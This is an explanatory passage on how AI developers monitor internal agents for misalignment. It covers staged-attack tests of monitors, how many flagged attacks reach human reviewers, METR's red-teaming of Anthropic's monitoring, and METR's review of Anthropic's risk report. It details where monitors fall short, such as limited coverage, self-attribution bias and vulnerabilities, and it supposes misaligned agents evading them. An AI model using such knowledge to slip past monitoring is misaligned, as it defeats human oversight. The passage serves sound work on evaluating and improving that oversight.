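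Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in summer 2026 and built a classifier to monitor them. It modified the classifier to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it. But keeping training and monitoring apart is difficult. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report disclosed that training had exposed models' chains of thought to grading pressure.

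### Testing monitors on live work

Real traffic is good for measuring false alarms. When bad acts are rare, almost every flag is a false alarm, and a reviewer can confirm this by reading a sample of the flagged actions. Misses are much harder to measure. In the example of a million actions, the single monitor misses 20 bad ones, which are among about 990,000 unflagged actions. A reviewer who read 1,000 of these at random would have a 98% chance of finding none of the 20.

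Developers therefore test monitors on staged attacks. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic construct transcripts that contain harmful actions and check whether their monitors flag them. The results are informative only if the staged attacks resemble what a misaligned agent would do. Tests on stored transcripts may also miss faults such as self-attribution bias, which was strongest when a model rated work it had just produced. A better test would have the current version of the agent carry out the attack with its usual tools, and give the monitor the result in the same format as ordinary traffic.

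The test should also measure how many staged attacks lead to a response. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of them, a second filter keeps 70% of those, and human reviewers recognise 80% of the ones they see. Only about half of the attacks then lead to a response, or about 13% if the monitor reads only a quarter of the traffic. GovAI points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how many of these reach a person. Anthropic's second filter passes about 50 cases a week to human reviewers, so if the monitors raise many false alarms, it has to discard most of what they flag. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of traffic they monitor, the share of staged attacks that pass each stage, and the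 delay before detection.

Outsiders have little other evidence. METR, which evaluates the risks of AI systems, assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about their offline monitoring. METR also had a staff member spend three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring, who found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

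In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's judgement of the August report. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but removed nothing. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. They considered the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. If they are right, the risk will rise as models become more capable, unless monitoring or alignment improves enough to compensate.
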